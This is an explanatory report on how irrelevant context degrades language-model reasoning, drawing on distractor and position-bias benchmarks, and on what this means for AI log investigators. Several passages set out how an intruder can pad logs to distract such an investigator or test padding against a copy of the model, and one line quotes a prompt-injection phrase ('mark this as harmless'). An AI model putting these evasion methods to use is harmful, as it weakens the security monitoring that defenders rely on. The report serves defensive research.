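# How irrelevant information degrades language model reasoning, and what this means for investigating logs an intruder can pad

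## What distracting information is and where a log investigator meets it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer a question less accurately when the input also contains irrelevant material. Researchers call this effect distraction. It matters because security teams have begun to use language models to search their machines' activity logs for signs of a break-in. Nearly everything in such a log is irrelevant to the break-in, and the intruder can add more irrelevant entries.

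A school arithmetic problem shows the effect. "Maria buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she keep?" The answer is 19, and it is still 19 if the problem adds that the brother is 9 years old. But the age looks like a number to use in the calculation. A model that answers 19 without the age and 10 with it has subtracted the age. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a study of how models fail on noisy inputs, uses a dataset of simple arithmetic problems like this one, with extra information that is only superficially related to them.

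The clause about the brother's age is a distractor, which is text in a model's input that neither helps answer the question nor changes the correct answer. If the clause instead said that the brother handed two pencils back, the answer would become 21, and the clause would be part of the evidence, which is the part of the input from which the correct answer follows.

### Tokens, the context window and attention

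Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation compares it to working memory and counts the model's response as part of it, so an input that fills the window leaves no room for an answer. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) notes that windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to more than a million. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, enough for several long novels.

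Inside the window, information passes between tokens by a mechanism called attention. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* together give a score, $z_{ij}$, which is high when the two match well. The model then converts the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(z_{i\ell})}$$

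Token *i* receives the values of the tokens before it and its own value, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so any text added to the input reduces the total weight on the rest.

For example, suppose the token that carries the evidence scores 3 and nine other tokens score 0. Since exp(3) is about 20 and exp(0) is 1, the evidence gets 20/29 of the attention, or 69%. Adding ninety more tokens that score 0 reduces its share to 17%. Adding a single lookalike that scores 3 to the original ten tokens reduces it to 41%, because the lookalike gets as much attention as about twenty tokens that score 0. But if the evidence scores 8, it gets 97% of the attention even among ninety-nine tokens that score 0. A real model also repeats this calculation in many parallel units, called attention heads, and through many layers, so a small share in one head does not by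 itself make the answer wrong.

### Five kinds of context

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies what irrelevant text does inside a model. It sorts the text around a question into five kinds. Its running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which the model should complete with "Berlin".

| Kind | Example | Relation to the question |
|---|---|---|
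| Supporting ("golden") | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Contains the answer |
| Contradicting ("counterfactual") | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Asserts a competing answer |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | Has the same form but concerns something else |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | Is a coherent statement from an unrelated field |
| Random | "Calculator." | Is a stray word or string that states nothing |

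Distraction concerns the last three. Supporting text is evidence. Contradicting text raises the separate problem of which source a model should trust, and a model that answers "Munich" has relied on a false statement. Text that gives the model orders, such as a log entry containing "mark this as harmless", is also a separate problem. Security researchers call it prompt injection, and it works because the model tends to follow instructions.

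Related text can help a model or distract it. The sentence about Paris, placed before a one-line question, can serve as a worked example of the expected answer. But when a model searches hundreds of passages, text on the right subject that lacks the answer competes with the evidence. Gao and colleagues therefore grade distractors by how closely they resemble the question. Their easy distractors repeat a few stock sentences about green grass and blue sky. The middle grade consists of Wikipedia passages picked at random. Kukreja and colleagues would class these as irrelevant, because they are coherent prose, and keep "random" for stray words. The hard distractors are Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returns for the question, after a language model has removed any that give the answer, even in paraphrase.

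In this report, filler is a distractor that does not resemble the question, such as repeated sentences, unrelated essays or blank space. A hard distractor resembles the question or the evidence in topic or wording but does not contain the answer. In a log, hourly reports of free disk space are close to filler for an investigator looking for a stolen password. An employee who mistypes a password four times and then gets it right leaves a hard distractor, because a successful guessing attack can leave almost the same lines.

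### What a log investigator does

Operating systems can record which files each process read, wrote or ran, and which network connections it opened or received. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in the United States, Britain and several other countries, recommends that each entry include an accurate timestamp, the type of event, a device identifier and the network addresses involved, with the user and the command where appropriate. Detection software monitors these records and raises alerts, many of them false. An investigator usually starts from an alert and tries to establish from the logs whether an attack took place and how far it went. A log investigator is a language model that does this work, either alone or as an agent with search tools.

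In the simpler form of log investigator, software retrieves a batch of log entries, places them in the model's context window and asks the model to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes this as a common design. A long log has to be split into fixed-size chunks, each sent to the model in a separate call. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in its benchmark, AuditBench. Each chunk held 1,000 raw log lines, or 400 lines of a more compact format, and came to between 100,000 and 128,000 tokens. The model judged each chunk separately, and a program pooled the outputs. With this method, if the steps of an attack fall in different chunks, the model never sees the whole attack in one call.

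The other form is an agent that queries a database. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) uses a test environment in which the logs of a fictional company fill 57 tables, some with more than a hundred columns. The agent writes an SQL query, reads the result, and either writes another query or submits an answer. A cap on the number of entries and characters per result keeps the context window from overflowing.

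Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, give the agent less freedom. A fixed overview query first counts the events and lists the most frequent alert types and network addresses. The model then picks up to four prepared queries, may add one of its own, and chooses keywords for a text search. A second call to the model summarizes the results. A third call, given only that summary, returns a verdict of malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. If further investigation is needed, the process starts a second and final round.

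When chunks of the log are pasted into the prompt, everything in the log reaches the model. An agent reads only what its queries return, so most filler stays in the database, but hard distractors match the same search terms as the evidence and are returned with it. If results are capped, a query with too many matches may return only a selection that omits the evidence, a risk unrelated to the model's attention.

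The amount of text to read depends heavily on the log format. One AuditBench scenario reproduces lateral movement, in which an intruder on one machine gains control of another. The logging tool wrote 1,782,760 raw lines in 180 seconds. The scripted attack was the only user activity on the machine, so nearly all of those lines recorded ordinary background activity by software. Reading them in chunks of 1,000 lines would take 1,783 model calls. Anand and colleagues judged raw Windows logs of this kind too voluminous to give to a model.

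They used a standard tool to rewrite the log so that each line records one relation: a subject (such as a process), an action, and the object it acted on. Removing redundant entries left 3,189 lines, or eight chunks, in which one event was the attack.

### What an intruder can add to a log

Even an outsider with no password can write text into a log. Pandey and Bhujang list the log fields such a person controls: the web addresses requested, the "user agent" text with which a browser identifies itself, the domain names looked up and the usernames tried at login. An intruder who already controls a process on a machine can add more. Goyal, Han and colleagues point out in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* that anyone who can attack a system can also take actions the attack does not need, and the audit log will record those too.

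Extra events of this sort are padding if they contain no instructions to the model and serve only to surround the real traces. Padding is a slightly awkward fit for the definition of a distractor, because an event that an intruder caused is, strictly, a trace of the intruder, and an investigator who recognised it as such would learn something. It works as a distractor only as long as the investigator mistakes it for ordinary activity, or at least finds nothing useful by following it.

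Researchers in this area usually assume that the intruder can add records but cannot change those already written. *SoK*, a survey of intrusion detection on individual machines (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), describes an attacker who chooses its actions but cannot corrupt committed records. Of the 38 detector papers Heinzl and Nissl audited, 28 either treat the records as trustworthy or put tampering out of scope. The survey distinguishes an attacker shaping its own behaviour from four powers over the evidence: changing file timestamps, deleting or delaying individual records, controlling one logger or host, and controlling every sensor. Padding requires none of these powers, so fairly weak intruders can do it.

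The assumption has limits. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, documents many groups that have cleared the event logs on Windows machines, which requires administrator privileges. The standard precaution is to forward each event promptly to a separate server. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the same advice and adds that many systems overwrite old entries once their storage is full. Where that happens, a flood of new events destroys evidence that a better model cannot recover, so padding is a problem of distraction only if the real traces survive.

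### How researchers score an investigator

Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, is the usual measure for short problems. Log investigations require finer measures because attack events are rare. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real attack events that the investigator finds. Precision is the share of flagged events that are real attack events. The false positive rate is the share of benign items flagged as malicious.

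In a hypothetical log of 10,000 events, 10 belong to an attack. An investigator flags 50 events, 8 of which belong to the attack. An intruder then adds 90,000 benign events. These do not distract the investigator, so it still finds the same 8 and misjudges benign events at the same rate.

| Measure | Original log | Log with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 8 of 10 = 80% | 8 of 10 = 80% |
| Precision | 8 of 50 = 16% | 8 of 428 = 1.9% |
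| False positive rate | 42 of 9,990 = 0.42% | 420 of 99,990 = 0.42% |

The person who checks the flags now has 420 false leads instead of 42, although the model judges each event exactly as well as before. A fall in precision on a padded log is therefore weak evidence of distraction. A fall in recall is better evidence, because the attack events are the same in both logs. The false positive rate can make the model look better than it is. If the model had raised only the original 42 false alarms on the padded log, the rate would have dropped to 0.04% only because there were more benign events.

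The false alarm rate also depends on whether lines or chunks are counted. Ten false alarms in 10,000 benign lines is a rate of 0.1%, but if each falls in a different 400-line chunk, 10 of the 25 chunks are wrongly flagged, a rate of 40%. AuditBench counts lines when the task is to locate an attacker's actions and chunks when it is to decide whether an alert is genuine. On the second task, Anand and colleagues count one true positive for an attack scenario if the model flags any of its chunks, but they count every flagged chunk of a benign scenario as a separate false positive. They also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high.

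Wu and colleagues score their agents with a reward between 0 and 1. A correct final answer earns 1. A wrong answer that contains the finding one step before the solution earns 0.4, and earlier findings earn progressively less, so an agent can average 0.5 without solving half the cases.

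## Experiments that add irrelevant sentences to short problems

Psychologists have reported since at least the 1970s that irrelevant information makes some children and adults worse at solving problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested language models for the same weakness. They started from GSM8K, a widely used collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems, and chose 100 that a model could already solve using at least one of their prompting methods. They inserted one irrelevant sentence into each problem, immediately before the question, and named the result GSM-IC, short for "grade-school math with irrelevant context".

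In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The inserted sentence might give the distance Jeanne's neighbor rides to the bus station, or the shoe size of someone called Ada. Shi and colleagues varied three features of the sentence: whether it was close to the problem's topic, whether it mentioned a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem, and whether its number was within a factor of ten of the problem's own numbers. They checked by hand that no sentence changed the answer. This produced 58,052 problems, and they used 4,000 of them, about 40 for each original.

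The table shows their results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family.

| How the prompt asked for the solution | Original problems | With one irrelevant sentence | Solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example with its steps ("chain of thought") | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
| One worked example split into subproblems ("least-to-most") | 94% | 77.5% | 18% |
| One worked example written as a program | 83% | 54.4% | 5% |
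| No example, only "Let's think step by step" | 44% | 29.0% | 1% |

The last column counts a problem only if the model solved every version that Shi and colleagues tried. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model solved 95 of the original problems, but for at least 89 of those, at least one of the added sentences made it fail. A single sentence chosen at random made it fail much less often. With the same prompt, the accuracy of a newer model, text-davinci-003, fell from 80% on the original problems to 68.4% with an added sentence, and it solved every version of 9% of the problems.

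The topic of the irrelevant sentence affected accuracy most. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of problems when the sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. Mentioning a relative or neighbor of a character lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 68.3%. The size of the number in the sentence mattered least (74.6% against 70.2%).

The model sometimes got a problem wrong without using the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the question is how much she spends in a year. The correct answer is $48. The inserted sentence is about her neighbor, who buys shampoo every 10 months. With the least-to-most prompt, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every 10 months and eventually arrived at $960. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it never used the 10 but left out the fact that each bar lasts two months, and answered $96.

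Shi and colleagues recovered part of the loss by telling the model to ignore irrelevant information, and more of it by taking a majority vote over 20 answers. Later papers extended the finding to other irrelevant sentences. *GSM-Plus* (2024) inserted sentences on the problem's topic, and *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) reports a significant loss of accuracy even in larger and more advanced models.

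### The kiwi problem

The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024), which added clauses that seem to affect the calculation but do not. The resulting dataset is called GSM-NoOp, after the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In the paper's example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has.

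The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. OpenAI's model was an early reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers.

Every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on GSM-NoOp. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini dropped the most, by over 65%, but OpenAI's o1-preview also declined significantly. The researchers noticed that models tended to turn phrases into operations regardless of context, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

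That conclusion depends on the clause being irrelevant, which is open to dispute. Read literally, the clause changes nothing, because small kiwis are still kiwis. But people expect every number in a school problem to matter, and the word "but" suggests that the five small kiwis should count differently. A pupil who subtracts them may have made the understandable mistake of thinking the teacher wanted only the good ones. If models do the same, some of their errors come from how they interpret the question and are weak evidence of whether they can ignore what they recognize as irrelevant.

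Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved GSM-NoOp problems before the question. Each solution ignored the irrelevant clause, which should have shown the models how to read such clauses. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This counts against the charitable reading, although both models are small and may have failed to learn from the examples. A test on people would be more informative, since it would show how often a careful reader also subtracts the five.

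Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, argued that many of the added sentences in existing datasets were too easy to spot, such as one giving the humidity in a pet shop when the question is about cats. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, write better ones, following rules that included a ban on "but" and similar words of contrast. In one of their problems, Albert eats two large pizzas and two small ones, and the text also gives the number of slices in a medium pizza.

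Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, solved 62.0% of the original GSM8K problems and 40.2% of these. It solved about 56% on two earlier datasets with added conditions. The comparison is suggestive, but GPT-3.5-turbo also checked the added clauses, and any clause it missed that changed the answer would count as a successful distraction.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models from 2025 kept high accuracy on GSM-IC even when they reasoned at length. This 2023 test, which adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem, is therefore no longer a good guide to what distracts current models. The experiments below use more distractors, or distractors that are harder to tell from the evidence.

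### More distractors and closer ones

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC, a benchmark of problems in which they could control the number of distractors exactly. A program draws a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose arrows show which quantity depends on which. It picks one path through the graph as the solution and turns unused nodes into distractors. It then writes each relation as a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

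In a typical problem, a campus has three T&T supermarkets, a science park has one more Zion Market than that, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the park has Zion Markets. Another sentence defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of these three numbers. The solver has to find the number of meat markets, which doesn't require that sentence. Unlike the sentence about Ada's shoe size, though, this one uses the same names and quantities as the solution, so a solver has to work backwards from the question to see that it is irrelevant.

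Yang and his coauthors gave six models problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems per condition. Their main measure counts a solution only if every equation is correct and uses quantities that the model has already defined. On five-step problems, xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy fell much less for final answers than for the working. Errors in the working may matter less in arithmetic than in an investigation, where someone has to act on the events the working lists.

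The same experiment suggests that distractors do more harm when the problem has more steps. The researchers fitted the error rate to a power of the number of distractors, and Grok-3-Beta's exponent rose from about 0.11 for two steps to about 0.49 for five. But the formula describes the trend loosely at best. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by almost four between one distractor and fifteen, whereas in the scores above Grok-3-Beta's error rate went from 57% to 81%.

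*Lost in the Noise*, by researchers at the Korean university KAIST, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois Chicago, covers a wider range of tasks. It uses eleven existing datasets, including competition mathematics, questions about document collections, and simulated customer service with tools. Models answer each question under four conditions: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a hard distractor that a language model wrote for that question. Each condition has 2,766 questions. The table gives the average scores of seven reasoning models, as published in January 2026.

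| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat history | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
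| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Hard distractors lowered every model's score the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest without distractors but lost a larger share of its score than gpt-oss-120b did, so a high score on clean questions did not guarantee resistance to distractors. Even adding a random document made every model lose at least 7% of its score.

The researchers' headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is so high in large part because they used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The smallest DeepSeek model scored 0.8% on one of the customer-service tasks with hard distractors, and this dominates its average. The losses are smaller with an ordinary average, but still large. The DeepSeek model's average across its eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls by 29%, compared with 38% in the published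 table.

The effect also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 87.7% to 83.2%, but DeepSeek-R1's from 76.0% to 41.4%. On MultihopRAG, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84% to 33%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 70% to 63.3%. How much distractors hurt therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and task, and a model's score on one kind of problem is a poor guide to its score on another.

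The hard-distractor scores may also overstate how much irrelevant text distracts models. The researchers filtered out distractors that helped with the question, but a document that suggested a wrong answer would have passed that filter. An error caused by such a document would come from relying on a false source rather than from distraction.

### Where distractors do little harm

Two experiments from November 2026 found models more resistant to irrelevant information. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) placed one target problem among a varying number of other complete problems and asked the model to answer only the target. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, consists of arithmetic word problems, chains of statements in which one thing turns into another, and analogies in which the model has to infer a hidden rule from examples. They tested five models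 with 4 to 14 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

Accuracy on arithmetic and on the chains stayed fairly stable as the number of surrounding problems rose to a moderate level, but accuracy on analogies fell sooner. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a second set of analogies offering another rule that the model might apply, whereas a second arithmetic problem is only something to skip. When they made the surrounding problems more similar to the target without adding more of them, accuracy fell on arithmetic and especially on analogies. It did not fall on the chains, because the question includes the names of the things in the target chain, which identify the statements to read.

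Rearranging the text did far more harm than adding to it. Gupta and colleagues took the same target and surrounding problems and mixed their sentences together, without adding new ones. Average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1% on arithmetic, from 97.9% to 83.7% on the chains, and from 49.7% to 18.5% on analogies. This result may matter more for logs than the others, because a chronological log interleaves the events of many processes and users. An intruder's five steps rarely appear next to each other like the sentences of a word problem, and padding would put still more events between them.

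Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested a simpler kind of reasoning. Their prompts contain four rules that form a chain (if A then B, if B then C, and so on), the fact that A holds, and the question of whether the last item in the chain is true. They scattered 1 to 128 distractors between the four rules. The distractors are rules about unrelated items, all with meaningless random names. They tested sixteen open-weight models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 20 prompts for each number of distractors.

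Nine of the sixteen models never fell below 95%, even with 128 irrelevant rules. The others mostly lost accuracy gradually. Three models scored 80% with 128 distractors, and the lowest score was 65%, from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 64 distractors. With only 20 prompts per condition, a score of 80% means four errors, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

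These scores look better than they should because the correct answer to every prompt in this part of the benchmark is "True", so a model that always answered "True" would get full marks without following the chain. In another part, Islam and colleagues added a rule that contradicted the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. All seven models without special training in reasoning scored zero or almost zero, and they usually still answered "True". This gives some reason to suspect a habit of answering "True", though the models may instead have followed the chain and missed the contradiction. Adding prompts with false conclusions would distinguish these explanations.

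Even if the result is taken at face value, it covers only easy distractors. The irrelevant rules share no names with the chain, so a model can find the relevant rules by matching names, much as it can in CogLoadBench's chains. In GSM-DC, the distractors mention the same quantities as the solution, and accuracy fell steeply with only fifteen distractors. The number of distractors seems to matter less than whether the question gives the model a way to recognize them.

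### Does longer reasoning help?

Most of the evidence suggests that more reasoning makes a model easier to distract, even though the model could use that reasoning to identify irrelevant sentences and ignore them.

*Lost in the Noise* sorts pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar they are in meaning. As similarity rose, the models wrote longer chains of reasoning and got fewer answers right. Long distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the increase was not just the result of having more to read. The researchers infer that the models were examining similar distractors as possible evidence. They also report that accuracy fell as the chains of reasoning grew longer.

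That pattern does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a confusing distractor could produce both longer reasoning and a wrong answer. Testing this would require varying the length of the reasoning while keeping the question the same.

Gema and colleagues added distractors to very simple counting questions. In a typical prompt, you are told that you have an apple and an orange, given one to five distractors, and asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. In one version the distractors are statements containing numbers, such as probabilities. In the other they are snippets of Python code that suggest another way of counting. Each version has 2,500 questions.

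Two tests examined the effect of reasoning length. In the controlled test, the model was told how much to think. In the natural test, the model decided for itself, and out of five answers to each question, the one with the shortest reasoning was compared with the one with the longest. Only the controlled test manipulates length directly. The natural test compares answers to the same question, but the model may reason for longer because an attempt has already gone wrong, so longer reasoning could be a result of the error rather than its cause.

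Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's strongest model in mid-2025, got almost every question right with little or no reasoning. In both tests, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length about questions with numerical distractors. With Python distractors, it fell to about 80% in the controlled test. The extra reasoning therefore does appear to have caused errors for this model. In the natural test, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five numerical distractors fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. The controlled test showed no such fall, which suggests that its long answers were mostly a sign of confusion.

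Gema and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning took up the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. The models seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt. The researchers point out that this can be a good habit, and an investigator who skipped details would do poor work, but it becomes a fault when the question is trivial and the details are meant to distract.

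By contrast, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 with numerical distractors hardly changed with the length of reasoning in the controlled test, though o3 also reasoned more briefly than the other two models. With Python distractors, it started from a lower accuracy and improved as it reasoned for longer. These results and the high scores on GSM-IC mean that long reasoning does not harm all models, even among those from the same year.

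Images allow a cleaner comparison of models with and without training in reasoning, because several image-reading models exist in both versions. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added a true but irrelevant detail to 506 pictures, such as charts and geometry problems, and had people check that the correct answers stayed the same. Their results date from June 2026.

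| Model | Trained to reason? | Original picture | With distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| Five reasoning models built on it | Yes | 71.9% to 83.4% | 61.3% to 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | No | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | Yes | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 76.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 81.6% | 78.1% |

Each of the six open reasoning models lost more accuracy than the model it was built on. Three of the five built on Qwen2.5-VL were more accurate than the original on clean pictures, but only one was still more accurate with distractors added. When Sun and colleagues blurred or otherwise degraded the same pictures, the reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as the originals, so their weakness was specific to distracting content.

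Wrong answers also mentioned the distractor more often than right answers did (53.4% versus 9.1% for GPT-5). This gap makes it very likely that the distractor contributed to the errors, although a mention does not prove that it caused a particular one.

GPT-5 is a partial exception to the trend, because it lost about half as much accuracy as GPT-4o, an older model without the same training in reasoning. A reasoning model can therefore be both more accurate and less distractible than its predecessor, but these two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning helped. Islam and colleagues' results are mixed too. Some reasoning models scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules, but the worst score in the test also came from a reasoning model.

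Longer reasoning therefore does not reliably reduce distraction. It seems to help some models and hurt others, so a security team that raised the reasoning setting to cope with a noisy log could not assume that it would help.

### From word problems to logs

These experiments are useful because they keep the problem the same and change only the text around it. If a model answers 190 without the clause about small kiwis and 185 with it, the clause is the likely cause. Most of the inputs are also short, so the errors show that irrelevant text can harm reasoning even when the model does not have to find one line among thousands.

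But school arithmetic may exaggerate the problem. Almost every number in an ordinary word problem is needed for the answer, so it is reasonable for a model trained on such problems to try using the number of small kiwis. A log investigator expects most lines to be irrelevant, and may therefore find it easier to ignore an irrelevant event than an irrelevant number.

In another respect, the word problems are too easy, because their questions are about something definite, such as Oliver's kiwis. The models in CogLoadBench used the names in the question to find the right chain. An alert that names a particular process or user helps an investigator in the same way. If the question is only whether anyone broke in, there may be no name to match, and any unusual event could be relevant.

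The experiments also use far less text than is realistic. The 128 irrelevant rules that Islam and colleagues used would fit on a few pages, while a single AuditBench chunk holds at least 100,000 tokens. We can't tell from these short experiments whether a loss of a few points with 128 distractors would stay small or grow with far more irrelevant text.

Few of the experiments involve tools, but one test in *Lost in the Noise* gave the models a document search and a calculator and let them work in several steps. The tools raised scores on clean questions but lowered them on questions with any of the three kinds of distractor. The researchers suggest that the models trusted whatever the tools returned and carried mistakes from one step into the next. If that is right, an agent that searches a log could be misled more easily than a model that reads an excerpt, at least once distractors appear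 in the agent's search results.

The distractors in these experiments came from templates, random selection, or writers, and no one adjusted them to make a particular model fail. The last column of the GSM-IC table comes closest to measuring the effect of an opponent. It shows how the model would do against someone who could try about 40 sentences on each problem and keep one that made it fail. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 would have failed on 94 of the 100 problems against that person, although its accuracy averaged across the sentences was 72.4%. An intruder who pads a log usually cannot see the investigator's answer and try again, but one with a copy of the same model could test the padding on a practice log.

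The experiments are also limited by the models they tested. The two studies from November 2026 used open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the newest closed model in any of the experiments is GPT-5, from August 2025. The distractors used in 2023 had become much less effective within two years, so the scores in this section don't reliably predict how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The finding most likely to hold for newer models is that distractors do more harm the more they resemble the evidence.

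## Experiments that move the evidence within a long input

Evidence can be anywhere in a log that fills a context window, whereas in a short word problem it is always near the question. Many models rely more on information in some positions than in others, a tendency researchers call position bias.

These experiments measure how the position of the evidence affects accuracy by changing only that position and keeping the question, the evidence, the distractors and the total length the same. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) put one document that contains the answer among nine that do not. They write ten prompts for each question, one for each position the document can take, so a consistent difference in accuracy between the ten must come from the position. They also write a prompt with only the right document, which shows the best the model can do, and one without it, which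 shows how often the model answers from memory or by luck.

### "Lost in the Middle"

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made the design well known with *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and supplied 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages with each. One passage contained the answer. The others were hard distractors, chosen by taking the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant to the question. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy with 20 passages, next to the two reference scores.

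| Model | No passages | Only the right passage | Right passage 1st of 20 | 10th of 20 | 20th of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 53.8% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy forms a U when plotted against the position of the passage that contains the answer. With that passage in the middle, the model did worse than with no passages. The comparison is a little unfair, because the prompt told the model to use only the passages, which may have kept it from giving answers it had memorized. The other three models did better with passages than without, wherever the answer appeared. For Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B the U was also shallow, with 4 or 5 points between the best and worst positions,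 so even in 2023 the size of the effect depended heavily on the model.

In the second task, the model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given identifier, the key. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but other models did badly when the pair was in the middle of a long list, scoring as low as 45.6%. When Liu and colleagues gave the key before the list as well as after it, every model became almost perfect. These models process text from left to right, so a key given only at the end cannot affect how they process the list. Repeating the question hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, though, where finding the answer takes more than an exact match.

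### Position bias in newer models

In later tests on longer inputs, models often did better the closer the evidence was to the end, instead of doing worst when it was in the middle. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-input tests, placed the evidence at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the evidence was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with it in the middle than at the start.

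*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the disagreement. The researchers tested six open-weight models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and measured each input as a share of the model's window. The U appeared in inputs that filled up to about half the window. In longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. If that pattern still applies, a 100,000-token AuditBench chunk would produce a slope in a model with a 128,000-token window and a U in a model with a million-token window. But the six models are now old, and newer ones may not change at the same point.

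On short inputs, the strongest models now show almost none of this bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 20 documents and 500 questions per language in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. Most models still showed a faint U-shaped pattern in accuracy, which was weaker in DeepSeek's models when they reasoned at length before answering. Part of a 2-point gap is probably chance, since the highest and lowest of five scores would differ a little even in a model with no bias. The gap was sometimes larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

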